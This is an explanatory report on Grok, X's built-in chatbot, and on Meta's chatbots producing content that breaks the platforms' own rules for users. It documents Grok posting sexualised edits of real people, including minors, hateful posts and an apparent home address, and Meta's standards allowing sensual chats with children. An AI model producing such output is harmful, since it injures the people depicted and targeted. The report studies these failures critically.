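# When a platform's own AI breaks the rules the platform sets for its users

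## What does it mean for a platform's AI to break the platform's own rules?

A platform is an online service, such as X, Facebook or Reddit, where users post content that others can see. The company that runs it sets rules for what users may post. Some of these companies have added their own AI tools to their platforms, and those tools can produce content that the rules forbid.

X, formerly Twitter, gives the clearest example. X forbids users to post sexualised edits of strangers' photographs. Yet around New Year 2026, users could ask Grok, X's built-in chatbot, for such an edit, and the Grok account would make it and post it publicly. Some of the pictures showed minors, "in apparent violation of its own acceptable use policy", according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026).

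### The parties

The developer is the company that trains the AI model. The deployer, which may be the same company, offers the model as part of a service. The platform is where the results can appear publicly. The user types the request. The person depicted may have no account on the platform and may not know that the picture exists.

xAI is Grok's developer, deployer and platform at once, since it trains Grok and owns X, where it offers Grok to users. (xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026 and now publishes its terms under the name SpaceXSI.) X's help page can obscure this, because it calls Grok "an enhancement of X's functions" and describes sharing user data with xAI much as it might with an outside supplier. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European NGO AI Forensics, treats X and xAI as a single entity. That view is more useful for deciding who could have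 prevented an image, because a platform that licenses a model from another firm has to ask that firm to retrain it, whereas xAI can retrain the model, switch off image editing and delete the post. A first-party AI feature is an AI tool that the platform's company builds or chooses and offers inside its own service, so both arrangements count.

Two kinds of image come up often. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. This includes AI-made images. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) puts sexualised deepfakes (realistic fakes) in the same category as "revenge pornography". Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children, which are illegal to make, hold or share in most countries.

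### A contract that binds the user

A usage policy is the set of rules a company makes for its users, whether it calls them terms of service, an acceptable use policy or community standards. In law these rules are usually part of a contract. LinkedIn (2024) tells new members in its user agreement that they are entering "a legally binding contract". X's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), a filing with the state, uses "Terms of Service" to cover the company's legal terms, rules and policies. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), a person accepts the agreement just by using Grok, without signing anything.

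*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of the rules that developers of general-purpose AI models set for their users, contrasts those rules with model cards, which look similar. In a model card, the developer describes a model and lists the uses it is not meant for, but the card has no legal force.

Most of the duties in the contract fall on the user. xAI applies its acceptable use policy to "anyone using our Service" and can suspend or close the account of anyone who breaks it. The company promises little in return. It supplies the service "as is", and SpaceXSI has users agree that they are "solely responsible" for the effects of using it, "including ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place". Users also agree to cover the company's costs if their use of Grok leads to a claim against it. xAI tried to enforce this agreement in July 2026,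 when it sued a user whom it accused of making CSAM with Grok, as Mike Masnick recounted in one of Techdirt's *Csam stories*. xAI argued that he had breached its terms and should pay for the lawsuits that his victims might bring against the company.

Strictly speaking, a chatbot such as Grok cannot break a usage policy, because it is not a party to one. A person who is depicted but has never used the service is not a party either. When people say that a platform's AI broke the platform's rules, they usually mean that it produced something a user could lose an account for making or posting.

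But "breaking the rules" can also be read more literally, because companies also present their rules as standards for content, whoever or whatever made it. According to AI Forensics, X's EU risk assessment states that AI-generated content is subject to X's rules and that X enforces them however the content was made. LinkedIn's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) similarly states that all content on the service must comply with its community policies. If a company means this, a forbidden image from its own chatbot breaks the rules in the ordinary sense, and leaving the image up is a failure to enforce them. Applying a rule less strictly to the company's own AI than to users, or not applying it to the AI at all, is an enforcement asymmetry.

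### Rules, training and the law

The rules for users are only one standard that an output can fail. The company also sets limits on what the model will do, through training and filters, and these are separate from the rules for users. On 14 January 2026, for example, X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). An image can also break the law of the country where someone makes or views it.

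An output can fail one of these standards and pass the others. If a developer trains its model to refuse all nudity and the model still draws a nude of an invented adult, the training has failed. But X allows adult nudity if the people in it consented and the user labels it, and a drawing of an invented person needs nobody's consent. The drawing is also lawful in many countries.

If Grok takes a photograph of a real woman in a winter coat and returns a picture of her in a bikini, it breaks X's current rules. The picture may still be legal in some places because lawmakers often define the offence around "sexually explicit" images, as AI Forensics complain. Nor does producing it necessarily go against the model's training. AI Forensics found that Grok produced such images in response to simple requests, with no safeguard for the user to get around.

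The opposite case, an illegal output that breaks no platform rule, hardly exists under the written rules, because X and xAI both forbid any unlawful use of their services. This general ban is again a duty of the user.

### What the rules forbid

The wording has changed a good deal, so the version matters. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2021), written when the company was still Twitter, prohibited users from "post[ing] or shar[ing]" intimate images without consent. X's *Private Content* (2024) also covered sharing, and its examples included images that "digitally manipulate an individual's face onto another person's nude body". Neither version covered someone who had such an image made and kept it. Both were also unclear about the bikini picture, which is not nude and does not move a face onto another body, although X could have called it "intimate".

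X's current *Non-consensual nudity policy* (August 2026) is much broader. Users may not "share, create, manipulate, distribute or threaten to distribute" content that sexualises an identifiable adult without explicit consent. Asking an AI tool for such content is a violation even if the attempt fails. X makes exceptions for satire, for non-sexual edits that criticise public figures, and for content the person depicted has clearly agreed to, for instance by replying with approval. It treats any sexualisation of a minor as the most severe violation and sends it to a separate team.

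xAI's own policy developed in the same direction. The nearest entry in xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) was a ban on "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", next to one on sexualising children. A bikini edit of an adult is arguably not pornographic. A sexualised picture of a child is a clear breach, which makes the pictures of minors the firmest ground for saying that Grok's output went against xAI's written policy. The company has since named the practice itself: SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, includes a ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons".

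Which of the two separate rulebooks applies depends on where a person uses Grok. SpaceXSI excludes Grok on X from its consumer terms and refers people there to X's terms instead. A person who sends the same request on X and in the standalone Grok app is therefore under a different contract each time.

### Who answers for the output

Both companies also have clauses about responsibility for what the AI produces. X's terms of 15 January 2026, which the monitoring service ConductAtlas reproduces in *User Responsibility for Posted Content* (2026), make users responsible for their content, which includes "inputs, prompts, outputs" and any information they get from the service. X announced this change on 16 December 2025 in *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), before the wave of public criticism of Grok at the turn of the year, so it was probably not a response to that scandal. X's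 *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) later extended users' responsibility, from 9 October, to features that "perform autonomous actions" on their behalf.

xAI gets to the same place through a definition. In its terms, what the user types is "Input", what Grok returns is "Output", and the two together are "User Content". SpaceXSI then states: "We are not responsible for User Content". It adds that offensive output does not represent the company's views.

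The label "User Content" is relevant to liability because legal protections in the US and EU depend on content coming from someone other than the company. In the United States, Section 230 shields online services from most liability for such content. In the EU, the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for users' illegal content until the host knows of it. A contract can call a chatbot's picture the user's content, but whether a court would agree is contested.

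X and xAI are not unusual in having such clauses. The image generator Midjourney makes users responsible for everything they "input or generate" with its editing and video tools, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas. ConductAtlas counts user-responsibility clauses at 298 of the 352 platforms it tracks, but that figure deserves some caution because one of its examples, from Pinterest, is about transferring the contract to another company, not responsibility for content.

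LinkedIn's clause is narrower than X's. The company added terms on generative AI to its user agreement in November 2024. It warns members that its tools may produce inaccurate or misleading text, asks them to review and edit the text before sharing it, and tells them that "you are responsible for ensuring it complies with our Professional Community Policies". That sentence makes members responsible only for what they share, whereas X's clause covers outputs whether or not anyone posts them. A newer version of LinkedIn's agreement, dated November 2025, keeps the responsibility with members, according to a machine-written summary from ConductAtlas.

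LinkedIn's agreement also mentions content that its tools generate and share automatically. In that passage, LinkedIn only advises readers to review the content carefully before relying on it, and does not name anyone as responsible for making it comply with the community policies.

### Three routes from the model to other people

Whether a platform's AI has broken the platform's own rules depends a lot on how its output reaches an audience. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude.

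On the first route, he makes the picture in a chat window and shows it to nobody. Neither his colleague nor other users can report a picture they don't know about, so only the company could notice it. X's older rules on sharing did not apply to this situation, but the August 2026 rules do. The picture may not be fully private, however, because some chatbots have a "share" function that can leave a conversation open to search engines, as AI Forensics points out.

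On the second route, he posts the picture himself. Platforms wrote their rules for this situation, in which a user chooses to publish something, others can report the post, and the company can suspend the account. Those procedures work much the same whether he used the platform's own AI, a rival's, or ordinary photo-editing software.

On the third route, the company's AI account posts the picture. He writes his request in a public reply to his colleague's post, and the chatbot replies in the same thread with the image. Grok worked this way on X. AI Forensics notes that its outputs there were public by default, while users of a standalone chatbot can decide whether to share what they get. The picture is public before he sees it, so he can't do the review that LinkedIn asks of its members.

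The route also determines how people can complain. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, directs people to X's reporting tools when Grok's content appears on X. The Grok app and website have a flag button, but only someone who can see the conversation can use it.

X's penalties are hard to apply to the third route. In 2021 the company promised to "immediately and permanently suspend" any account it identified as the original poster of non-consensual intimate media. In the 2026 version, X says it "may suspend" such an account. The man in the example has broken the current rules by asking for the picture, but the account that first posted it is Grok's, and X does not mention Grok in the policy.

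## What happened when Grok undressed people on X?

Grok could edit photographs in public on X for about eight months before the practice became a scandal. The dates come from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report on its investigation into X and xAI, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Grok first made images on X in August 2024, using another firm's model. xAI replaced that model with its own in December 2024, the month to which *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) dates Grok's full integration into X. The public Grok account began making images from written requests in March 2025 and editing existing pictures about a month later. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at keeping a person's face recognisable in an edited picture.

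On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button only took users to Grok's own website, where they could edit the picture and then download it or post it on X. The edits that appeared in replies came from the Grok account, which had offered them since the spring. News reports at the time, such as *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), nevertheless described image editing as a new feature. The Canadian commissioner noted that most of the concerns were about the Grok account. The button may have mattered mainly because it showed many more people what Grok could do.

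### Four steps become one

Before Grok, someone who wanted a fake nude of a real person usually needed a nudification tool, an AI system that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude or sexual one. Fontana and colleagues break the older process into four steps:

1. Get a tool, usually a dedicated app or website, or a model that someone has trained for the purpose.
2. Find a photograph of the person and upload it.
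3. Generate the picture in private.
4. Post it somewhere else.

Each step took some effort, and posting the picture was a separate decision from making it. Posting it also gave the host platform a chance to check the upload.

On X, a single public reply replaces all four steps. Anyone can tag Grok's account, the photograph is usually in the thread already, and Grok's reply makes the result public. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, describes the case of Maddie, a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. On New Year's Day she woke up to find that a stranger had asked Grok to remove her boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and that a second stranger had then asked for something more revealing.

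Most people who tagged Grok did so under somebody else's post. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the data report behind AI Forensics' policy brief, draws on 50,000 posts that tagged Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person tagging Grok was not the author of the original post. These figures cover every kind of request, including questions, and at least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. Some of the original posters were teenagers who had asked Grok for a harmless edit of their own photograph, such as one showing them as a ballerina. Men then asked for sexualised versions in the same thread, and Grok made them.

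### From New Year to the mid-January block

According to an analysis included in a timeline in *Live Coverage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), users were getting revealing pictures out of Grok in growing numbers by 20 to 22 December. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they learned of the problem on 28 December and started their crisis protocol that day. The same day, the Grok account apologised for an image of two girls, whom it estimated to be 12 to 16 years old, in sexualised clothing. Several news reports quoted posts like this one, which the chatbot had written, as if they were company statements.

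On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Interest in the feature "exploded", according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

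X's first official response came on 3 January. Its safety team promised to remove illegal content and suspend the accounts responsible, and warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make such content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that the statement contained no apology for how Grok worked. Musk, who had reacted to the controversy with a laughing emoji the day before, made the same threat in almost the same words.

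The companies later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that "adversarial users" had got around Grok's safeguards by using innocent-sounding words. Some users probably did, but AI Forensics found that plain requests also worked, so circumvention can't explain the whole surge.

X limited the Grok account's image features to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). By then the crisis protocol had been running for at least eleven days. The number of images fell a lot, but the limit mostly changed who could make them. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards, AI Forensics found. People could still use the standalone Grok app for free, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

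The 14 January block on editing real people into revealing clothing applied to the Grok account worldwide, including for paying users. For other ways of using Grok, X promised to block such pictures only where they are illegal. Huo (2026) reported for NPR that paying users in some countries could therefore still undress people in private chats with Grok on X, and that the standalone version had no restrictions. Conger and colleagues found that on X itself, Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

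xAI gave the Privacy Commissioner of Canada a different account. It said that it had started blocking sexualised deepfakes on the Grok account on 8 January and had extended the same measures to the chatbot inside X and to the standalone app on 14 January. The first half of this fits the outside evidence. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half around New Year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, so most of the fall came before or just as X announced the block. The second half fits badly. Journalists at Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge were still getting nude images of real people from the standalone app and website on 15 January, and the New York Times reported a week later that the restrictions did not reach them. Either xAI had not applied the measures there or they did not work.

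### How many images were there?

Several groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexualised. Their estimates differ mainly because the groups counted different things on different days.

Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies social media and deepfakes, examined what the Grok account posted over 24 hours from 5 to 6 January. According to The Star, she identified about 6,700 images an hour as sexually suggestive or "nudifying". That is about 161,000 for the day. The five other leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour. If that average is for each site, Grok still posted about 17 times as many as the five combined.

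Conger and colleagues got the total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one that identified images containing women and one that classified images as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

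The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that Musk has sued over earlier research on X, used a wider definition. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. CCDH used AI to help analyse a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok made 4.6 million images over the eleven days studied, so that share implies about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

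Bouchaud also had 20,000 images, mostly from before the surge, and used Google's Gemini model to classify them. Gemini classified about 53% as showing a person in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini.

| Count | Period | What it counted | Share of Grok's images | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh, in The Star | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% | 6,700 |
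| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 8,300 |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 11,400 |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | No total |

The 41% and 65% figures could both be right, because they use different definitions. The newspaper's 41% leaves out men and was deliberately cautious, while CCDH's 65% includes everybody and any swimwear. The bikini picture that Musk shared of himself would meet CCDH's definition but not the newspaper's. The figures are therefore not the low and high ends of a single estimate, which would be 1.8 to 2.9 million sexualised images out of 4.4 million.

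Bouchaud's data support this reading. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those images showed women, so about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing. That is close to the newspaper's 41%, although Bouchaud used a different AI model and mostly earlier images.

Oh's estimate has the highest share of sexualised images but the lowest hourly rate, which over nine days would come to only 1.4 million sexualised images. If 85% of that day's images were sexualised, Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour in total, whereas Tweet Binder's count implies an average of over 20,000. The day she chose fell in the middle of the surge, so it was probably not a quiet one. More likely, she saw only part of what Grok posted. In that case, her hourly figure is too low, and her 85% is reliable only if the part she saw was representative. The same problem affects an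 even lower estimate from the AI-detection company Copyleaks, quoted by Indicator, of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. That estimate covered only the "observed image stream".

The bigger problem is that the three large counts classify images by what they show, without establishing whether the person in the picture exists or consented. Some will have shown invented people, or users who asked for a picture of themselves. So the "3 million sexualised images" were not all NCII, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how many were.

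Consent makes no difference for children, but CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images rests on only 101 cases. These were the sexualised images of likely children in its sample, about 0.5% of the total, which CCDH scaled up to 23,338. Even if CCDH judged every age correctly, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Bouchaud found fewer. Gemini classified 2% of Bouchaud's images as showing somebody aged 18 or younger, and a manual check of those found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000. This doesn't refute CCDH's estimate, because Bouchaud's images are mostly earlier and the definition is narrower, but it suggests that "thousands" is safer than "23,000". According to South West Londoner, 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

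### What continued after the block

Soon after X announced the new limits, nine Reuters reporters tested them with dozens of prompts, and Grok still produced sexualised images, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). The test doesn't show how often other users got such images.

The study by Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology comes closer to answering that. In late 2025 they asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request it, and X refused. So they set up ten accounts that, at random times of day, opened the page listing Grok's replies and saved the roughly twenty most recent conversations. They concede that this probably broke X's rules. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected 2.04 million conversations.

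Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, about one in forty. The researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. They used Qwen3.5, an open AI model that can read text and images, to check whether the user in each of these conversations had explicitly asked for an intimate or sexualised image of a real person, and whether Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both conditions. One of the researchers then checked all of these by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041.

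The researchers could not ask the people in the pictures whether they had agreed, so they used the wording of each request as a rough guide. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person shown. Excluding these leaves 1,469 cases, or 2.94%. This is a better estimate of NCII than any of the January counts, although a user who writes about "her" may have her permission, and users who claim to be the person shown may be lying.

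To check the model, three of the researchers labelled 200 conversations themselves, half of which the model had flagged. They agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.73 for each question (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Judged against their majority vote, the model wrongly flagged many conversations, so the researchers checked every flagged case by hand. The model caught more than 98% of the real cases in the sample, which the researchers take to mean that they missed few.

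This may be too optimistic. In so small a sample, a single missed case would produce a catch rate of 98.3%, and that case would have been among the 100 conversations the model had not flagged. If the model also missed one in a hundred of the roughly 47,400 conversations it left unflagged in the full data, there would be about 470 more cases, and the estimate would rise from 3% to about 4%. One case is too few to correct the estimate, but 3% is more likely to be too low than too high. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures are another reason it may be too low, since X may have removed some of those pictures for breaking its rules.

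The rate varied from day to day, mostly in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%. No single burst could account for the total.

CCDH's figure of 65% of Grok's images in January can't be compared with the Delft researchers' 3% in March, because CCDH counted any picture of a person in swimwear, while the Delft researchers required an explicit request about a real person. The Delft researchers also have no data from before the block, so they cannot say whether it helped. AI Forensics used the same measure before and after X's changes and found a fall from about half to below 10%, which is better evidence that the changes had an effect. X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. The commissioner replied that it was unclear what total had been halved.

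Even at 3%, the problem had not necessarily become small. The sample alone contained 1,526 confirmed cases, or about 41 a day, and the study left out private chats, the standalone app and conversations that users deleted before the researchers could save them.

#### Who the targets and the users were

In 86% of the abusive conversations there was a single target. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women, and the model's gender labels were almost always right when the researchers checked them. The model also labelled 25% of targets as content creators, 24% as celebrities and 23% as private individuals, with smaller groups of adult performers and politicians, but these labels were right only 52% of the time. The researchers regard the share of private individuals as a cautious estimate because the model placed some of them in other categories, but with so many errors it could be too high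 or too low. The safest conclusion is that the targets included many people who were not famous. Musk was among the public figures whom users targeted most often.

Most requests were to change the person's clothing, and others were to change the pose, body or setting. Three quarters of the conversations combined two or more kinds of change. Many of the requests would look harmless without the photograph, so Fontana and colleagues argue that a filter has to consider the whole conversation, including the pictures, before Grok posts anything.

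The researchers also found that 839 of the 19,998 people who requested an image made the requests that led to the abusive cases. Nine of them accounted for 309 cases, a fifth of the total, and the 170 with more than one case accounted for 56%. Suspending persistent offenders, as X had promised in January, could prevent a good deal of abuse. But the other 669 users had only one confirmed case each, and a suspension would come after Grok had posted the picture.

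### The findings of April and June

NBC News reported in April that Grok was still producing sexualised images of real people. X's safety team replied that X prohibits users from generating "nonconsensual explicit deepfakes" and from using its tools to undress real people. In June, Wired reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of well-known women, including a member of the US Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some were cartoonish and others looked like real footage. Users had shared a few of them on X days earlier. After Wired asked about the material, it disappeared from Grok's website, and X removed the posts linking to it for breaking the platform's rules.

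These pictures reached the public differently from the ones in January. Users made them with Grok Imagine, where results are private by default, and then chose to share them. Wired could see only what people had shared, so it could not tell how much more there was. Researchers who spoke to Wired thought xAI's filters had reduced the undressing of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter moderation.

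xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it had also improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and had stopped non-paying users from making pictures in the Imagine section of the standalone app. The commissioner had recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. They declined, and in the final report of 11 June the commissioner concluded that they had still not shown it.

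## Where else has a company's own AI broken the rules it sets for users?

Grok has also posted antisemitism, Holocaust denial and what looked like a celebrity's home address on X. AI tools from Meta, OpenAI, Reddit and Microsoft have produced harmful content too. Not all of it would have broken a written rule if a user had posted it.

### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

X's general rules forbid users to attack people over their race, ethnicity or religion, or to promote violent and hateful groups. On 8 July 2025, the Grok account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of these replies came without users prompting Grok for such content. A user who posted them would have broken both rules. Grok published them as public replies from its own account, as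 it did five months later with the pictures of people it had undressed.

X users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, complained, and the posts came down the same day, according to Reuters' *Antisemitic Posts on X by Grok Chatbot Raise Questions about Musk's xAI* (2025). That evening xAI paused all of Grok's replies. In its first statement, the company said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Presumably xAI had no such check before, or its check didn't work.

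xAI apologised at the end of the week and explained what had gone wrong. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. Staff noticed strange replies the next morning and ran experiments, including taking out parts of the instructions, to see which ones mattered. They blamed three lines, which told Grok to be blunt without worrying about offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, as a human would. Together these made Grok go along with whatever was already in a thread. If earlier posts contained hate speech, Grok added more. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

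xAI attributed the posts to an accidental change. But Czopek (2025) pointed out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the 4 July weekend xAI had deliberately told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The posts peaked within a day of the accidental change and several days after the deliberate one, which fits xAI's account. Still, xAI chose the blunt tone, even if it did not choose the antisemitism, because one of the outdated lines meant much the same as the instruction that staff had just added.

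It was also the company's second such explanation in two months. In May, Grok had denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

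xAI acted much faster in July 2025 than it did over the undressing, when it took at least eleven days to limit Grok's image features. One likely reason is that an accidental change is easy to reverse. Image editing was a feature that xAI wanted to offer, so there was no earlier version that it wanted to go back to.

### The half-hour suspension

X has suspended Grok's account at least once, on 11 August 2025, for less than thirty minutes according to Gizmodo. X gave no official reason, but the Daily Beast linked the suspension to X's rules on hateful conduct. Grok gave users several explanations, including a technical bug, those same rules, and its own statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. It also told one user that it had not been suspended. Grok's answers are not good evidence, because a chatbot does not necessarily know why the company acted. *Chatbot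 Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* reports that Musk made the same point and called the suspension "just a dumb error".

If X suspended Grok, the one time it is known to have done so, over the statement about Gaza, then the statement probably didn't break X's rules for users. The rule on hateful conduct protects people, not governments, and X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) says the company will not act against criticism of institutions. Earlier, in July, when the breach was much clearer, X paused Grok's replies but kept the account open.

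The episode does settle a practical point. X can suspend Grok's account as it would anyone else's, and can restore it within minutes.

### Holocaust denial, a home address and football disasters

In November 2025 Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus and not for mass executions. Newsday describes this as language "long associated with Holocaust denial". The Auschwitz-Birkenau State Museum drew attention to the post and argued with the chatbot about it on X. *Next Holocaust denial by Grok*, from heise online, reports that the museum also wrote that the post violated X's own guidelines.

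The museum had a good case. X prohibits denying that a mass murder took place and names the Holocaust as an example. The rule applies only when the denial comes "with abusive context", and X could argue that a dry answer about ventilation and typhus has none. But X lists calling such an event a "hoax" as an example of what it prohibits. Grok had called the killings a "narrative", and a user who posted the same answer could not count on avoiding a penalty.

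The post went up on a Monday and was still there on Wednesday evening, with a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. By then the Paris prosecutor's office had added it to an existing investigation of X. Grok later posted that the claim was wrong and that the post was gone, DW reported. The company had acted faster in July, when it removed posts within a day. It may simply have been easier to miss one French post than a flood of English ones, although by Wednesday the museum and the French authorities had both drawn attention to it.

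Soon afterwards Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a picture of his vandalised front lawn. A user asked Grok where it was. Grok replied in public that it was Portnoy's home and gave an address in Florida, according to Engadget's *Grok would prefer a second Holocaust over harming Elon Musk*. X forbids users to publish another person's home address without permission, and Portnoy had shared only a photograph. Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*, wrote only that Grok "appeared" to have revealed the real address. If it did, this is one of the clearest breaches, because identifying it doesn't require judging tone or intent.

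EPIC, an American privacy group, thinks Grok probably got the address from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal details. Such details are often legally available, but the databases that hold them are crowded and take some effort to search. In a follow-up, Futurism found that Grok was very good at searching these databases and matching the results with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. Other leading AI companies had set up at least a few obstacles to this. xAI did not respond to Futurism's questions.

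The next public row came in March 2026, two months after the row about undressing. Anonymous users asked Grok for "vulgar" posts about Liverpool and Manchester United, and it wrote some about the deaths of players and supporters. The posts mocked the 1958 Munich air disaster and the death of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota. They also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 crush at Hillsborough stadium, which led to 97 deaths, according to Sky Sports.

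It is less certain whether these posts broke a rule. Blaming the victims of a disaster is different from denying that it happened, and supporters of a football club are not one of the groups that X protects from hateful conduct. X does forbid content that "harasses, shames, or degrades others", and the people who asked for the posts wanted to offend, but X warns that it will not act against every insult. Vurley (2026) reports in *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'* that the football posts were part of a larger batch, some of it racist, which X began to investigate that weekend. The racist posts would have broken the rule on hateful conduct.

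Both clubs complained to X, and the British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reported that some posts were gone on 9 March and others were still visible. Sports Illustrated credited the clubs with getting X to take posts down.

Unlike in the July posts, Grok did what the users wanted in this case, so X could have penalised the users as well. X's later ban on asking an AI tool for forbidden content is part of its policy on non-consensual nudity, so a request for abuse about a dead footballer would have to fall under another rule.

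### What Meta allowed its chatbots to say

Staff at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, approved some objectionable content in writing, whereas nobody has shown that staff at xAI approved a particular hateful post.

"GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages, set out what the company's chatbots could generate. Reuters obtained it in August 2025. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News. The standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

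The passage on race is the easiest to compare with Meta's rules for users. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* forbids direct attacks on people over their race on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Someone who posted an essay claiming that Black people are less intelligent would very probably break that rule. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot would normally write the essay in a private conversation, and the user would break the rule only by posting it. The document shows what Meta permitted its chatbots to write, but not how often they wrote it.

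In Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies how technology companies regulate speech, said the passage on race puzzled her. She distinguished between a platform letting a user post troubling content and the platform producing it. A company can defend the first as tolerance of other people's speech, but it can't defend what its own product writes that way. Meta's rules on race were nonetheless looser for its chatbots than for its users, when one would expect them to be stricter.

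Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent questions but before it published. Meta then called their inclusion an error, according to a letter to the company from Senator Markey's office. The guidelines included sample compliments about the body of an eight-year-old, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Someone had to write those and decide that they were acceptable, so a reviewer overlooking a sentence in 200 pages would not fully explain the error. Meta later stopped its chatbots from discussing romance or self-harm with teenagers.

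### Celebrity chatbots, some of them made by an employee

Meta also gives users a tool for building their own chatbots. Later in August 2025, Reuters found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's services that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities without permission. Some made sexual advances or generated intimate pictures of the stars. Users built many of them, but a Meta employee built at least three, including two of Swift, according to KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*.

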